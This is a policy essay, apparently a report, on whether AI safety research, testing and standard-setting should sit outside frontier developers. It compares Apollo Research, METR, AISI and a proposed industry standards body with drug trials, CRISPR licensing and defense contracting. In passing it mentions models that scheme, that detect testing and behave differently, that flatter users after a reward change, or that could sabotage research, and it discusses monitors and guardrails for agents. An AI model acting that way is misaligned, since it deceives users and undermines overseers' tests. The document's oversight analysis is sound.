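Measurements of how far followers lag don't settle which effect is larger. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the hacking abilities of closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry put the gap at six to seven months in October. For general ability, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. These gaps reflect the followers' own research as well as distillation, job changes and theft, and SCSP warns that a shrinking gap doesn't show which of these caused it to shrink.

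The gaps give a rough idea of how much sooner a leak would spread dangerous abilities. If open models reach today's hacking abilities in about six months anyway, a thief who steals a model's files from a licensee gets those abilities about six months early. AISI describes this period as the time defenders have to prepare, so losing it could do serious damage even though the abilities would have spread eventually.

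The evidence suggests that new competitors matter more than imitators in the long run. Copying mostly helps a laboratory follow the frontier, while OpenAI and Anthropic advanced it as new competitors. But their founders left their previous employers without a formal split prompting them to, and nobody knows how many more such companies a policy of separation would create. There are also no public figures on how often model files are stolen from licensees. Nor is it known how long rivals take to match a model that no outsider could ever query. Anthropic could provide a first estimate by publishing the test scores of its internal Model 2 next to those of the models it sells.

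## Can a safety laboratory work well outside the companies that build the models?

An independent safety laboratory would take over only part of the safety work, so it would avoid most of the leaks that come with a license or a spin-off. It also wouldn't have to build frontier models to survive. It could invent safety methods, test a company's models or set industry standards. These jobs require different kinds of access, and independence helps some much more than others.

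### What an outsider needs to see

| Job | With a customer's account | With deeper access to the model | With training records and staff interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing safety methods | Design tests and monitoring tools | Study the model's internal workings and try new ways of training it | Learn which problems arise in practice and whether a method fits the company's process |
| Testing a company's models | Find common faults and ways around the safeguards after release | Test before release, with filters off, and read the model's reasoning | Learn what training rewarded, and whether staff skipped a review |
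| Setting standards | Draft rules from published research | Check that a test really separates dangerous models from safe ones | Learn which rules companies can follow, and whether they do |

Researchers can invent many safety methods with little access to a company's models. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that outsiders can develop tests, and methods for attacking a model, through an API. Research on internal mechanisms requires a model's weights, but the model doesn't necessarily have to be the newest. Downloadable models are more useful for this research now than in 2023, because the best are only months behind the frontier, and a researcher with enough chips can study them without any company's permission.

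An outside laboratory can't test a particular company's model by downloading a different one. A customer's account gives access to the model only with its filters on. Suppose the model would answer every dangerous request, but the filters stop 99 of every 100. A tester with a customer's account would see a failure rate of 1%, while an employee or a thief using the model without filters would get an answer every time. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) versions of its models that didn't refuse requests, along with unpublished details of its safeguards. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed some of them.

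Even testers with full access to a model learn little about how the company made it. A tester who knew in April 2025 that OpenAI had started rewarding GPT-4o for users' thumbs-up clicks would have had good reason to test for flattery. Testers would also have to talk to staff to find out whether Altman misled Murati about a safety review, because no test of a model could show that.

Writing standards requires the least access to models, but a body that knows nothing about the companies' daily work may write rules that nobody can follow. For example, requiring people to read every transcript of an agent's work would sound sensible to an outsider, but agents produce far more transcripts than people could read.

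### Research outside the companies

Ho and colleagues analyze an international "AI Safety Project" modeled on the particle-physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER. It would have its own engineers and a lot of compute, recruit leading researchers, and get access to models through agreements with developers. One reason for such a project is that companies tend to spend too little on safety research, because everyone benefits from it, including competitors who didn't pay for it.

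The main worry is that the project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build frontier models. The researchers might then understand those models less well, and the companies would have fewer people who could spot a danger. Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles in the project. That would help the project understand the models, but researchers who kept a salary and shares at a developer would still have a conflict of interest.

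The worry is also justified only if the companies would otherwise put these researchers to good use. When OpenAI broke up Rosie Campbell's team, a well-funded outside project could have hired people like her without taking away expertise that OpenAI was still using.

The project's other problem is access, because its researchers could copy a model's weights, imitate the model from its answers or learn how to build a similar one. Ho and colleagues would limit membership and divide up sensitive information, while still letting other scientists check the results. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they were well placed to know how reluctant developers would be to grant access. They left open whether the project would be the best way to make models safer.

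The government-funded safety companies proposed in *Independent AGI Safety Companies* would have more power. They could audit projects, order fixes and block unsafe releases, and a charter would protect them from daily politics, much as a central bank's does. If a legislature agreed, this would settle the question of access. Staffing would still be a problem, because developers recruit the same people. *Independent AGI Safety Companies* puts private AI investment in the United States at $109.1 billion in 2024, compared with tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars in public and philanthropic money for safety. Even if safety funding were $200 million, the ratio would be more than 500 to 1.

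The proposal also creates a conflict of interest, because the same safety company would design safeguards and then certify the models that rely on them. If its alarm system failed to detect a misbehaving agent, the company would have to report its own failure.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Ho's co-authors, took another approach in June 2025, when he launched LawZero with about $30 million from donors. LawZero is a nonprofit in Montreal that develops its own AI systems. Its main project, Scientist AI, is meant to estimate how likely statements are to be true, without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail for companies' agents. Before an agent deleted a database, for example, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and the guardrail would block the deletion if that chance was above a set limit.

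LawZero has complete records of its own training, and no developer can take them away. But a guardrail has to understand what an agent is doing, which is difficult if the agent is much more capable. LawZero started with 2.5% of what Discovery Loop has raised, far too little to train a frontier model. If it found the money to keep up, it would become one more organization that knows how to build frontier models. Anyone who stole its model could also turn it into an agent fairly easily by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal. Developers would still decide whether to install the guardrail.

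Independence probably matters less for inventing methods than for the other two jobs, because other researchers can check a published method no matter who invented it. A monitor that catches more misbehaving agents is just as useful if it comes from Google. The best reason to do some of this research outside the companies is that a company may neglect methods that would slow its products down and may not publish those that would help a rival.

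### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, shows how a testing laboratory can become more commercial. It became a public benefit corporation in January 2026, partly because demand for its tests was growing. It also argued that safety research and tools were far behind what frontier systems require, and that a company could more easily grow to the necessary size. It expects AI safety to become a large market, which it intends to "build out and shape".

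Apollo planned to sell its monitoring software for coding agents first to companies at the frontier of developing or using agents, and later to a broader market. Some of its first customers could therefore be the developers whose models it tests. The investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first funding round, and philanthropists still fund part of its research and policy work.

Besides keeping its product team separate, Apollo took other steps to protect its mission. The new company paid the nonprofit for its intellectual property at a price set by an outside firm, so investors didn't simply receive what donors had funded. Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI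 in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize it.

The board had three seats in January, so the other two directors could outvote Kokotajlo. On a six-seat board, the mission directors would have two votes. The announcement mentions no veto for them, though Apollo said it was working on further safeguards. Their main power is probably the ability to resign publicly, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust.

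### Does selling safety bring the conflict back?

Selling safety services brings back part of the conflict of interest that separation was meant to remove. An evaluator has no reason to hurry a release because it has no model to launch, but it does depend on its customers. Suppose it earns $3 million a year from each of three developers and $1 million from donors. A report that angers one developer puts 30% of its income at risk, and that customer would be hard to replace because there are only a handful of frontier developers.

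Selling monitoring software creates the opposite pressure, to exaggerate the danger, since people who think AI agents are dangerous will buy more of it. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company's governance team works on policy for internal deployment and loss of control, and this work could also increase demand for monitoring. The two pressures don't cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the general danger and still go easy on a particular customer, and both would be good for business. There is no evidence that Apollo has done either.

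An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid affects how truthfully they report. Industrial plants there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and chose and paid them directly. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, who published the results in 2013, changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Auditors working under the old rules often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. Under the new rules, they reported more truthfully and the plants polluted less.

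AI developers could set up a similar pool. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support for outside assessments unpredictable and insufficient. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, to be started by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded. In the example above, an evaluator paid from such a fund could anger a developer without losing $3 million. But this works only if somebody other than the developers chooses the evaluators. Repeating the measurements would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second inspector can put a probe in the same chimney, because nobody has an equally reliable instrument for detecting a scheming model.

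### Testers inside the building

Apollo Research now argues that outside testers have to work inside the companies. In a September 2026 post, it wrote that testing only the final version of a model couldn't have caught incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It wants "embedded evaluators" with the same access as employees, who would check specific safety claims and publish their findings.

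Most of the year's well-documented incidents support this argument. An evaluator who receives a finished model a few weeks before its release can help with the release decision, but can't affect anything that happened earlier. If companies keep some of their strongest models for themselves, there may be no release to test.

OpenAI has agreed to a pilot of embedded evaluators, which Apollo Research described in November. The pilot involves six evaluators, lasts four months, and covers training, evaluations and internal deployment, with public reports that also disclose the limits of the work. Six people can't follow everything that a company's agents do. If each read 50 transcripts every working day, they would get through 1,500 a week, while Anthropic's monitors alone flag about 100,000. Embedded evaluators will therefore have to spend most of their time checking whether the company's own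 monitoring works.

The evaluators will also depend on their hosts. OpenAI controls their logins, and people who work beside a team for months tend to see its problems as the team does. A longer fixed term would help, as would a public list of everything the evaluators asked for and didn't get. The list would let readers judge whether a reassuring report came from a thorough inspection.

### How METR and AISI pay for their independence

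METR and AISI avoid Apollo's commercial conflict in different ways. METR relies on donations, including $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which gathers money from large donors. It has said it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and compute credits. AISI is part of the British government, which gave its predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023.

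| | Apollo Research | METR | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Investors, customers and some donors | Donors | British taxpayers |
| Deepest access so far | OpenAI's training, testing and internal deployment, in the pilot | The strongest internal models of four developers, and unpublished information about their use | Unreleased models, some without refusals, and details of safeguards |
| Main pressure on its judgment | Keeping and winning customers | Keeping the developers' cooperation | The government's other interests in AI |

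METR's funding leaves it free to criticize developers, but it can only inspect what they show it. For METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about the model's training, which made the evaluation much more informative than a test of the public product. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before it could be published. This requirement may not have changed the report, but the power to block publication gives a company influence over an evaluator even if the company doesn't pay it.

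A government can protect its testers from pressure from donors and customers, and AISI can employ people with security clearances to study weapons risks. But the British government also wants AI companies to invest in the country, and in 2025 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. Ministers can also change an institute's priorities more easily than donors can change a charity's. In 2025, the government changed "Safety" in the institute's name to "Security" and moved its focus toward crime and national security.

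All three organizations rely on developers to give them access voluntarily. A developer that dislikes a report can delay or limit access to its next model, or choose a friendlier evaluator. Evaluators know this, which puts them under pressure similar to that on a laboratory with one funder. Independent funding therefore solves only part of the problem for evaluators, who also need a right of access that the developer can't withdraw.

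### The companies' own standards body

The White House has pushed developers toward outside checks without giving anyone the right to carry them out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The pledge is voluntary, and the companies set no date for finishing the audits. They have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place. At first, the auditors may have little to audit against except what each company has written for itself.

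Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been preparing a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), which would write common standards. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays The Information's report that they hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would follow the model of FINRA, the self-regulatory organization for US brokerage firms. Nobody has yet said what SAFA could do to a company that broke its rules.

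Li (李) writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, that SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define what companies must do to keep their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models.

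The idea began as something closer to a regulator. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a body under federal oversight, with independent experts and open-source representatives on its board. It would eventually write tests that developers hadn't seen, so they couldn't train their models to pass them. Once the process had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass before entering the US market. Amodei wanted to go further, with a federal agency that could block a release from the start, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

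The White House drafted an order for a public-private body, but Li reports that the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the brokerage industry funds FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The September plan models SAFA on FINRA but leaves out government supervision, an important part of that model.

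The three companies don't appear to have published a funding plan. Hassabis expected technical staff and large-scale tests to require substantial money, mostly from industry, and without a government partner SAFA has few other sources of funding. The companies would also have control at first, since their working group is choosing the leaders. The group has discussed former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, among others. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano are possible scientific advisers, though the group hadn't approached everyone on its list.

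Those are serious people, and Barnes would bring experience that no company employee has. But their appointment would create new ties. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that can halt OpenAI's releases, and he also advises CAISI. Barnes would help write the rules for accrediting auditors while running an organization that could apply for accreditation. Some overlap is probably unavoidable because the field has so few experts. That makes it more important that none of them owes the job to the companies they would judge.

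SAFA's power to decide who counts as a frontier developer also affects competition. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round of assessments, but that SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models crossed its thresholds. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would be a small expense for Google but would equal two-thirds of LawZero's initial funding. Even a sensible standard could help the companies that wrote it, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether those companies had chosen the details for safety or for competitive advantage.

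*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting several private bodies compete to set standards for AI developers, with government authorizing and overseeing each body. A developer that chose to join one and met its standards would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The standards would apply to the whole company, so they could cover internal deployment as well as products. Competition might produce better rules than a single committee would, but developers could also shop for the most lenient body, and Ball includes safeguards against this. He also points out that developers who share safety information directly may break antitrust law, which is a practical reason to share it through an outside body.

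Standard setting gains the most from independence. It requires the least access to confidential information, and a biased standard affects every company and every later audit. A standards body should therefore consult developers without letting them appoint its leaders or control its budget.

Testing gains nearly as much from being independent of the developers, but only if the testers have access inside the companies. A well-informed employee will often find more than an honest outsider with only a customer's account. The best arrangement would probably be for a standards body to assign and pay evaluators who work inside the companies, with a right of access and a right to publish. Developers can keep inventing most safety methods in-house, provided that outside researchers have the money and chips to work on the problems developers neglect.

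## What does the drug industry show about separating discovery, testing and sales?

The drug industry has divided discovery, testing and sales among different organizations for decades, and economists have measured the results far better than anyone has in AI. Published drug trials tend to favor their sponsors, but this bias shrank after medical journals and governments demanded more disclosure, without any company being broken up. Small research firms with nothing to sell are slower than large companies to drop a weak drug.

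### Who does what

A new drug often begins in a university or a small biotechnology firm. Oxford University, for example, owns a company that manages its researchers' inventions, licenses them for royalties and helps researchers start firms, as Garrison (2020) explains in *How the 'Oxford' Covid-19 vaccine became the 'AstraZeneca' Covid-19 vaccine*. A larger company may then buy such a firm or form an alliance with it to license its drug. In an alliance, each side's control rights depend on its bargaining power.

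A new drug normally has to go through three phases of trials on people before anyone can sell it in the United States. Phase I mainly tests safety, usually on fewer than 30 people. Phase II also tests whether the drug works, on up to a few hundred patients, and Phase III may need thousands. Drug companies hire contractors to run many of these trials. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then decides whether the drug company may sell the drug.

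The organizations that discover, test and sell a drug can have different owners, but the company that hopes to sell it usually pays for the testing. An estimated 70% of trials have industry funding.

### The same drugs with different funders

Trials funded by drug companies could show better results simply because companies fund tests of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same drugs but had different funders.

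The drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and, over the next decade and a half, was the sole funder of 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that had other funding. All 17 trials assigned patients to the drugs at random, and neither the patients nor the people assessing them knew who was taking which drug.

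The full comparison covers 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, with 1,215 groups of patients. Oostrom counted a drug as sponsored if its manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial or had ties to one of its authors. She mainly measured how far each drug outperformed the placebo or, in trials without one, the least effective drug. The average lead was 0.35 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely results vary), and sponsorship added 0.17, so a drug looked 49% more effective when it was sponsored. It was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in its trial.

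Paroxetine, another antidepressant, showed a much larger benefit in trials that its maker sponsored. In those trials, 47% of patients on paroxetine responded to treatment, compared with 31% on a placebo. In trials the maker did not sponsor, 25% responded to paroxetine and 23% to the placebo.

The effect was largest, at 83%, when Oostrom compared only trials with industry funding, probably because the rival companies had opposing interests. For antipsychotics alone, it was smaller and could have been due to chance. Psychiatric trials also rely on an observer's rating of the patient, which leaves more room for judgment than a blood test does, so the 49% figure may not apply to other drugs.

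### How fair trials can produce misleading evidence

Most of this effect seems to come from what companies did with the results. Sponsored trials were more likely to reach a journal if the company's drug had done well, while a good result made little difference to publication for drugs without a sponsor. Sponsors don't seem to have rigged the trials themselves. Oostrom checked the dosage, length and size of the trials and the age, sex and initial condition of the patients, and none of these explained the effect, though unrecorded differences may explain some of it.

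Suppose a company runs four fair trials comparing its drug with another that is equally good. By chance, its drug finishes six points ahead in the first trial, two ahead in the second, two behind in the third and six behind in the fourth. The average difference is zero. If the company publishes only the first two trials, doctors will read that its drug is four points better, and they won't find anything wrong with either trial.

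To estimate how much evidence was missing, Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them. That suggests there were roughly four trials for every one with known results. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that Oostrom could find, including them would eliminate about 90% of the sponsorship effect. This estimate has a large margin of error, but it suggests that hidden results are the main cause of the effect.

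An independent safety laboratory could contribute to the same bias even if all its tests are honest. If an AI developer receives the laboratory's reports and chooses which ones to release, the public will see mostly the reassuring ones. A laboratory therefore needs the right to publish its results, as well as separate ownership from the developer.

### What disclosure changed

In 2005 a group of leading medical journals began to require preregistration, which meant they would publish a new trial only if the researchers had entered it in a public registry before enrolling patients. The journals had some power over drug companies because the companies want published trials for their salespeople to show to doctors. A company could still abandon an unfavorable trial, but outsiders could now see that the trial existed and ask what had happened to it.

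Oostrom found a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was close to zero among preregistered trials, though they made up only 12% of the sample. Preregistration may not explain the whole drop, because attitudes to transparency were also changing, and in 2007 the United States passed a law requiring companies to report the results of many trials. Compliance with that law was estimated at below 50%, and by 2020 nobody had had to pay a fine.

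Supporters of separation can cite this study because it shows that money affects the evidence even in randomized trials run by trained scientists. Opponents can cite it because most of the measured bias went away even though drug companies kept funding trials of the drugs they sold. Disclosure is far cheaper than splitting a company, so it makes sense to try it first. But disclosure can't help if a company skips a test to meet a launch date, because there will be no result to disclose.

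An AI developer could register each major safety test in advance, along with the score that would count as a failure, and publish the result either way. Enforcing this would be harder than in medicine. A drug trial needs hospitals, patients and an ethics committee, so many people know about it. An AI developer can run many tests overnight without telling anyone, then register the one it expects to pass. To detect this, an outsider would need access to the developer's records, which is one more reason to have evaluators on site.

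### Are small research firms more careful?

One might expect a firm with no sales force or products to judge its discoveries more objectively than a large drug company does. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, compared how the two kinds of firm handled 235 cancer drugs that entered Phase I trials between 1990 and 2002. All the firms were publicly traded. The small firms had annual revenue of at most $30 million and typically only one or two drugs in development. Guedj and Scharfstein also divided the small firms by whether they had at least $30 million in cash.

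| | Large firms | All small firms | Small firms with less cash | Small firms with more cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in Phase I | 139 | 96 | 55 | 41 |
| Moved to Phase II within two years | 63 (45%) | 59 (61%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of these, moved to Phase III within three years | 22 (35%) | 8 (14%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |

The small firms were more likely to continue developing a drug after Phase I, but their drugs did worse afterwards. Tumors shrank in about 12% of patients in the large firms' Phase II trials and 6% in the small firms'. The FDA eventually approved 29% of the large firms' drugs that had moved quickly to Phase II, and 8.5% of the small firms' drugs that had done so.

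Guedj and Scharfstein blame the managers' personal stake in continuing. Suppose a Phase II trial costs $24 million, close to the average at the time, and a drug that succeeds in it would be worth $250 million. If the firm stops now, it can sell the drug for $1 million. Shareholders should want the trial only if the chance of success is at least 10%, because 10% of $250 million is $25 million, which equals the cost of the trial plus the $1 million the firm gives up by not selling. But if the managers also value their jobs and their years of work on the drug at $10 million, they will go ahead even when the chance is only 6%. A manager at a large company has other drugs to work on and can drop the weakest without losing their job.

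The evidence is against the alternative explanation that the small firms were taking bigger risks for bigger rewards. Their drugs were no more novel on average, and the few that reached the market sold less, averaging $108 million in the third year after launch compared with $204 million for the large firms' drugs. An alliance with a large company made little difference to whether a small firm went on to Phase II.

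Success rates can still mislead. *A Breath of Fresh Air?* (Arora et al., 2009) points out that firms also drop promising drugs for commercial reasons, so a low success rate may reflect how a firm chooses its projects more than how good its research is. Continuing with a weak drug isn't necessarily dangerous either, since Phase II patients have consented and doctors monitor them. The study is about willingness to stop a project rather than safety itself, but safety decisions often require that willingness.

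In the cancer study, the small firms with the most cash were the least selective. A cash reserve would help an independent AI laboratory resist a funder who wanted a risky release, but a laboratory with one big model and several years of money might likewise struggle to abandon a training run that was going wrong. It would need someone who had the power to stop the project and whose career didn't depend on it, such as a director who also oversaw other projects.

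### Oxford's license to AstraZeneca

Oxford's COVID-19 vaccine is a good test of a nonprofit license because the university wanted the license to secure a low price for the whole world. Fortune (2020) reported that Oxford promised in April 2020 to donate the rights to any drugmaker. Adrian Hill, one of the vaccine's inventors, said he didn't believe in exclusive licenses during a pandemic. But Oxford couldn't make billions of doses, and Bill Gates reportedly urged its scientists to find a large partner. On April 30, Oxford announced an agreement with AstraZeneca. The license followed on May 17 and was exclusive, according to the British government's supply contract on Contracts Finder.

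AstraZeneca's former research chief, Mene Pangalos, told Britain's official COVID-19 inquiry that under the company's deal with Oxford, the university would continue its own trials with AstraZeneca's support and the company would handle everything else (Pangalos (2024), *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Mene Pangalos*). AstraZeneca also agreed to sell the vaccine at no profit to every country during the pandemic, and to low-income countries permanently. It has since supplied more than three billion doses to over 180 countries, so Oxford got much of what it wanted.

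The weak point was the definition of "pandemic". Garrison assumed that the World Health Organization would have to declare the pandemic over. But *Advanced Purchase Agreements for Covid-19 vaccines* (Boulet, 't Hoen and colleagues, 2021) found that AstraZeneca had kept the right to decide. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Gript, a memorandum with a Brazilian manufacturer set the end at July 1, 2021, unless the company believed in good faith that the pandemic wasn't over. AstraZeneca ended the no-profit period in October 2021, except for 58 poorer countries. The WHO didn't end its global emergency until May 2023. The AGI clause in OpenAI's license to Microsoft had a similar flaw.

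Outsiders could hardly check AstraZeneca's no-profit promise even while it lasted. Scourse (2022), in *Access to information in COVID-19 contracts and agreements*, reports that Oxford rejected campaigners' requests for the license and released it only after a formal complaint, with the pricing terms blacked out. Britain withheld the price it had paid, calling it commercially sensitive, and its Contracts Finder (2020) notice gives the total value of a contract for 100 million doses as £1. Known prices ranged from $2.50 to $8 a dose, depending on the country and manufacturer. AstraZeneca reportedly offered to open its accounts to the US government, and Boulet and colleagues urged the European Commission to verify the no-profit claim and publish the result.

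### The half dose and the outdated data

Oxford and AstraZeneca monitored the scientific work much more closely. Two joint committees, with observers from the British government, met about once a month in the first year. But the meetings couldn't provide information that neither side had. In April 2020 Oxford estimated that a liter of vaccine material would yield 5,000 to 8,000 doses, but tests over the following months pointed to 1,900 to 2,500. The estimates differed because Oxford had only made small batches, not because anyone had hidden information.

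The best-known mistake happened in one of Oxford's own trials, where more than a thousand British volunteers got roughly half the intended first dose because Oxford had overestimated the strength of one batch of vaccine. The team noticed that the volunteers' side effects were unusually mild, found the problem and told the regulator, which let the trial continue under a revised plan. The results, announced in November 2020, showed 90% protection in the half-dose group and 62% among people who received two full doses. The announcement combined these into a headline figure of 70%.

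Pangalos told Reuters that the half dose was "serendipity", but its better result was less impressive than it looked. Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, and many of its members had waited longer for their second dose. Later analysis suggested that the longer wait was a more likely reason for the better result than the smaller dose. In his statement to the inquiry, Pangalos said that Oxford's trial design was complex and that people outside the scientific community had not understood the results well. The way Oxford and AstraZeneca announced the results probably added to the confusion.

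The university had no profit to protect, yet it still made the error and took part in a confusing announcement. But it couldn't easily have kept the error from the authorities. *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Andrew Pollard* (2024) says that the regulator had to approve the plans for each British trial and inspected the program twice in 2020. Pollard, who led the trials, found the inspections useful but very time-consuming.

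The 2021 dispute was over a separate trial that AstraZeneca ran itself, mainly in the United States. On March 22 the company announced that the vaccine was 79% effective. The independent board of experts monitoring the trial had seen more recent data, and complained to the company and US health officials that the announcement might have relied on outdated information. The officials made the complaint public within a day. On March 25 AstraZeneca published an updated figure of 76%.

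The correction was small but impressively fast, and its speed didn't depend on who owned the vaccine. The board could see the data as they came in, it could complain to officials outside the company, and those officials were willing to embarrass a manufacturer in the middle of a pandemic. Few outside testers of AI models have all of these advantages. METR, for instance, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.

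### Gene editing with forbidden uses

The Broad Institute, a nonprofit research center in Massachusetts, holds important patents on CRISPR, a tool for altering genes, and has used its licenses to forbid certain uses. Its 2016 license to the agricultural company Monsanto banned three, according to Rozen's *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*. Monsanto could not make gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population and could disrupt ecosystems. It also could not create sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new ones every year, or modify tobacco for smokers. An earlier license to the biotechnology firm Editas banned changes to human embryos, eggs and sperm.

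*The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini, Curnutte and colleagues, 2017) describes several advantages of this method. A patent owner can act without waiting for legislation and can fit the restrictions to each licensee. Courts can enforce a license, but they can't enforce most professional guidelines. But restrictions make a license less valuable to the owner, so an institution that needs the money may prefer not to question licensees closely.

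Neither Rozen nor Guerrini and colleagues describe any system for checking that licensees obey the rules. The Broad Institute could sue a company that broke them, but only if it found out. Farmers would notice sterile seeds when the seed they saved didn't grow, but an experiment on embryos in a private laboratory could stay secret for years. Similarly, outsiders can test a public chatbot for behavior its license forbids, but they can't see what an army does with a model on a classified network.

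The bans also don't reach everyone. The Broad Institute's *Licensing gene editing systems* says the institute has granted more than 200 non-exclusive licenses since 2014, but academic and nonprofit researchers don't need a written license. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR. The contracts with Monsanto and Editas didn't apply to his experiment. He was punished under public law instead, when a Chinese court sent him to prison for illegal medical practice.

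A patent covers the method, so even a company that learns to use CRISPR on its own needs permission to sell the results where the patent applies. Caribou Biosciences, the main alternative source of CRISPR rights, had licensed rival patents from the University of California, and it also excluded human embryo editing and gene drives from its own *Caribou Limited Use Label License*. By contrast, an AI laboratory can restrict only its own model, and a customer it turns away can go to any competitor with a similar one. But if the laboratory runs the model on its own servers, it can enforce its restrictions by cutting off a customer's access, which the Broad Institute cannot do with CRISPR.

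### Why the comparison with AI only goes so far

The drug industry can tolerate poor incentives in its research firms partly because those firms don't decide which drugs reach patients. Most of the weak cancer drugs in Guedj and Scharfstein's study never got to market. The FDA also sees more trial results than doctors do. Companies had to show it the bad results from their antidepressant trials, but could keep them out of journals. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records on 74 of these trials with what journals had published. The FDA considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared to be positive.

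Most AI developers face no such legal requirement. The US government has held up some releases, but without published criteria. If a research laboratory split off from its product company under these conditions, one or both of them would still decide whether a model was safe enough to sell. Drug discoverers and sellers have separated within a system that checks them both, so their experience is weak evidence of how a split would work without such a system.

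A drug is also much easier to approve than an AI model. The regulator approves a specific substance and manufacturing process for certain medical conditions, and the manufacturer needs permission for major changes. An AI company may change its model every few weeks, and a small change can greatly affect the model's behavior, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users. Unlike a drug, some AI models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

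The most important difference between drugs and AI models is that a drug can do little harm until someone takes it, so drug regulators can concentrate on trials and sales. An AI model can break into another company's systems while its developer is still testing it, or sabotage research in which it takes part. In that respect, a frontier AI lab is more like a lab that handles dangerous viruses, where safety rules have to start long before there is a product.

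Researchers need permission from a regulator and an ethics committee before they give a new drug to the first volunteer, a check that gets less attention than the FDA's final approval. For Oxford's vaccine, the regulator reviewed the first trial in seven days and the ethics committee in four. Pollard says the ethics review was as strict as in normal times. The closest equivalent for AI would be an outside review before a company lets a new model work on the company's own systems, whether or not it plans to sell the model.

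## What does defense contracting show about separating advisers from builders?

Since 1960 the US Air Force has paid one organization to plan and check its rockets and satellites, and other companies to build them. The split removed a conflict of interest, because the adviser has no hardware to sell. It is harder to tell whether the split also prevented accidents. The Air Force cut back on independent checks in the mid-1990s, and three of its large rocket missions failed within nine months in 1998 and 1999, but the record doesn't show that the cuts caused the failures.

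### The missile adviser that could not build missiles

In 1954 the Air Force wanted an intercontinental missile quickly, but neither its own officers nor the aircraft companies had the skills to manage the whole program. It hired a new firm, Ramo-Wooldridge, as systems engineer, to work out how the engines, guidance and warhead would fit together and to direct the companies that made them.

Advisory work pays little compared with its influence. According to a 1985 Los Angeles Times profile, *Aerospace Corp.: Profile Low, Power Great*, engineering and architecture services typically account for 3% to 6% of the cost of a large military program. On a $1 billion program, the adviser would earn $30 million to $60 million, and most of the rest would go to the builders. An adviser that also built hardware could earn far more by writing specifications that suited its own factory, or by marking down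 a rival's bid. Even an honest adviser could be biased, since engineers tend to trust designs that resemble their own. Rivals would also be reluctant to show their work to an adviser that competed with them.

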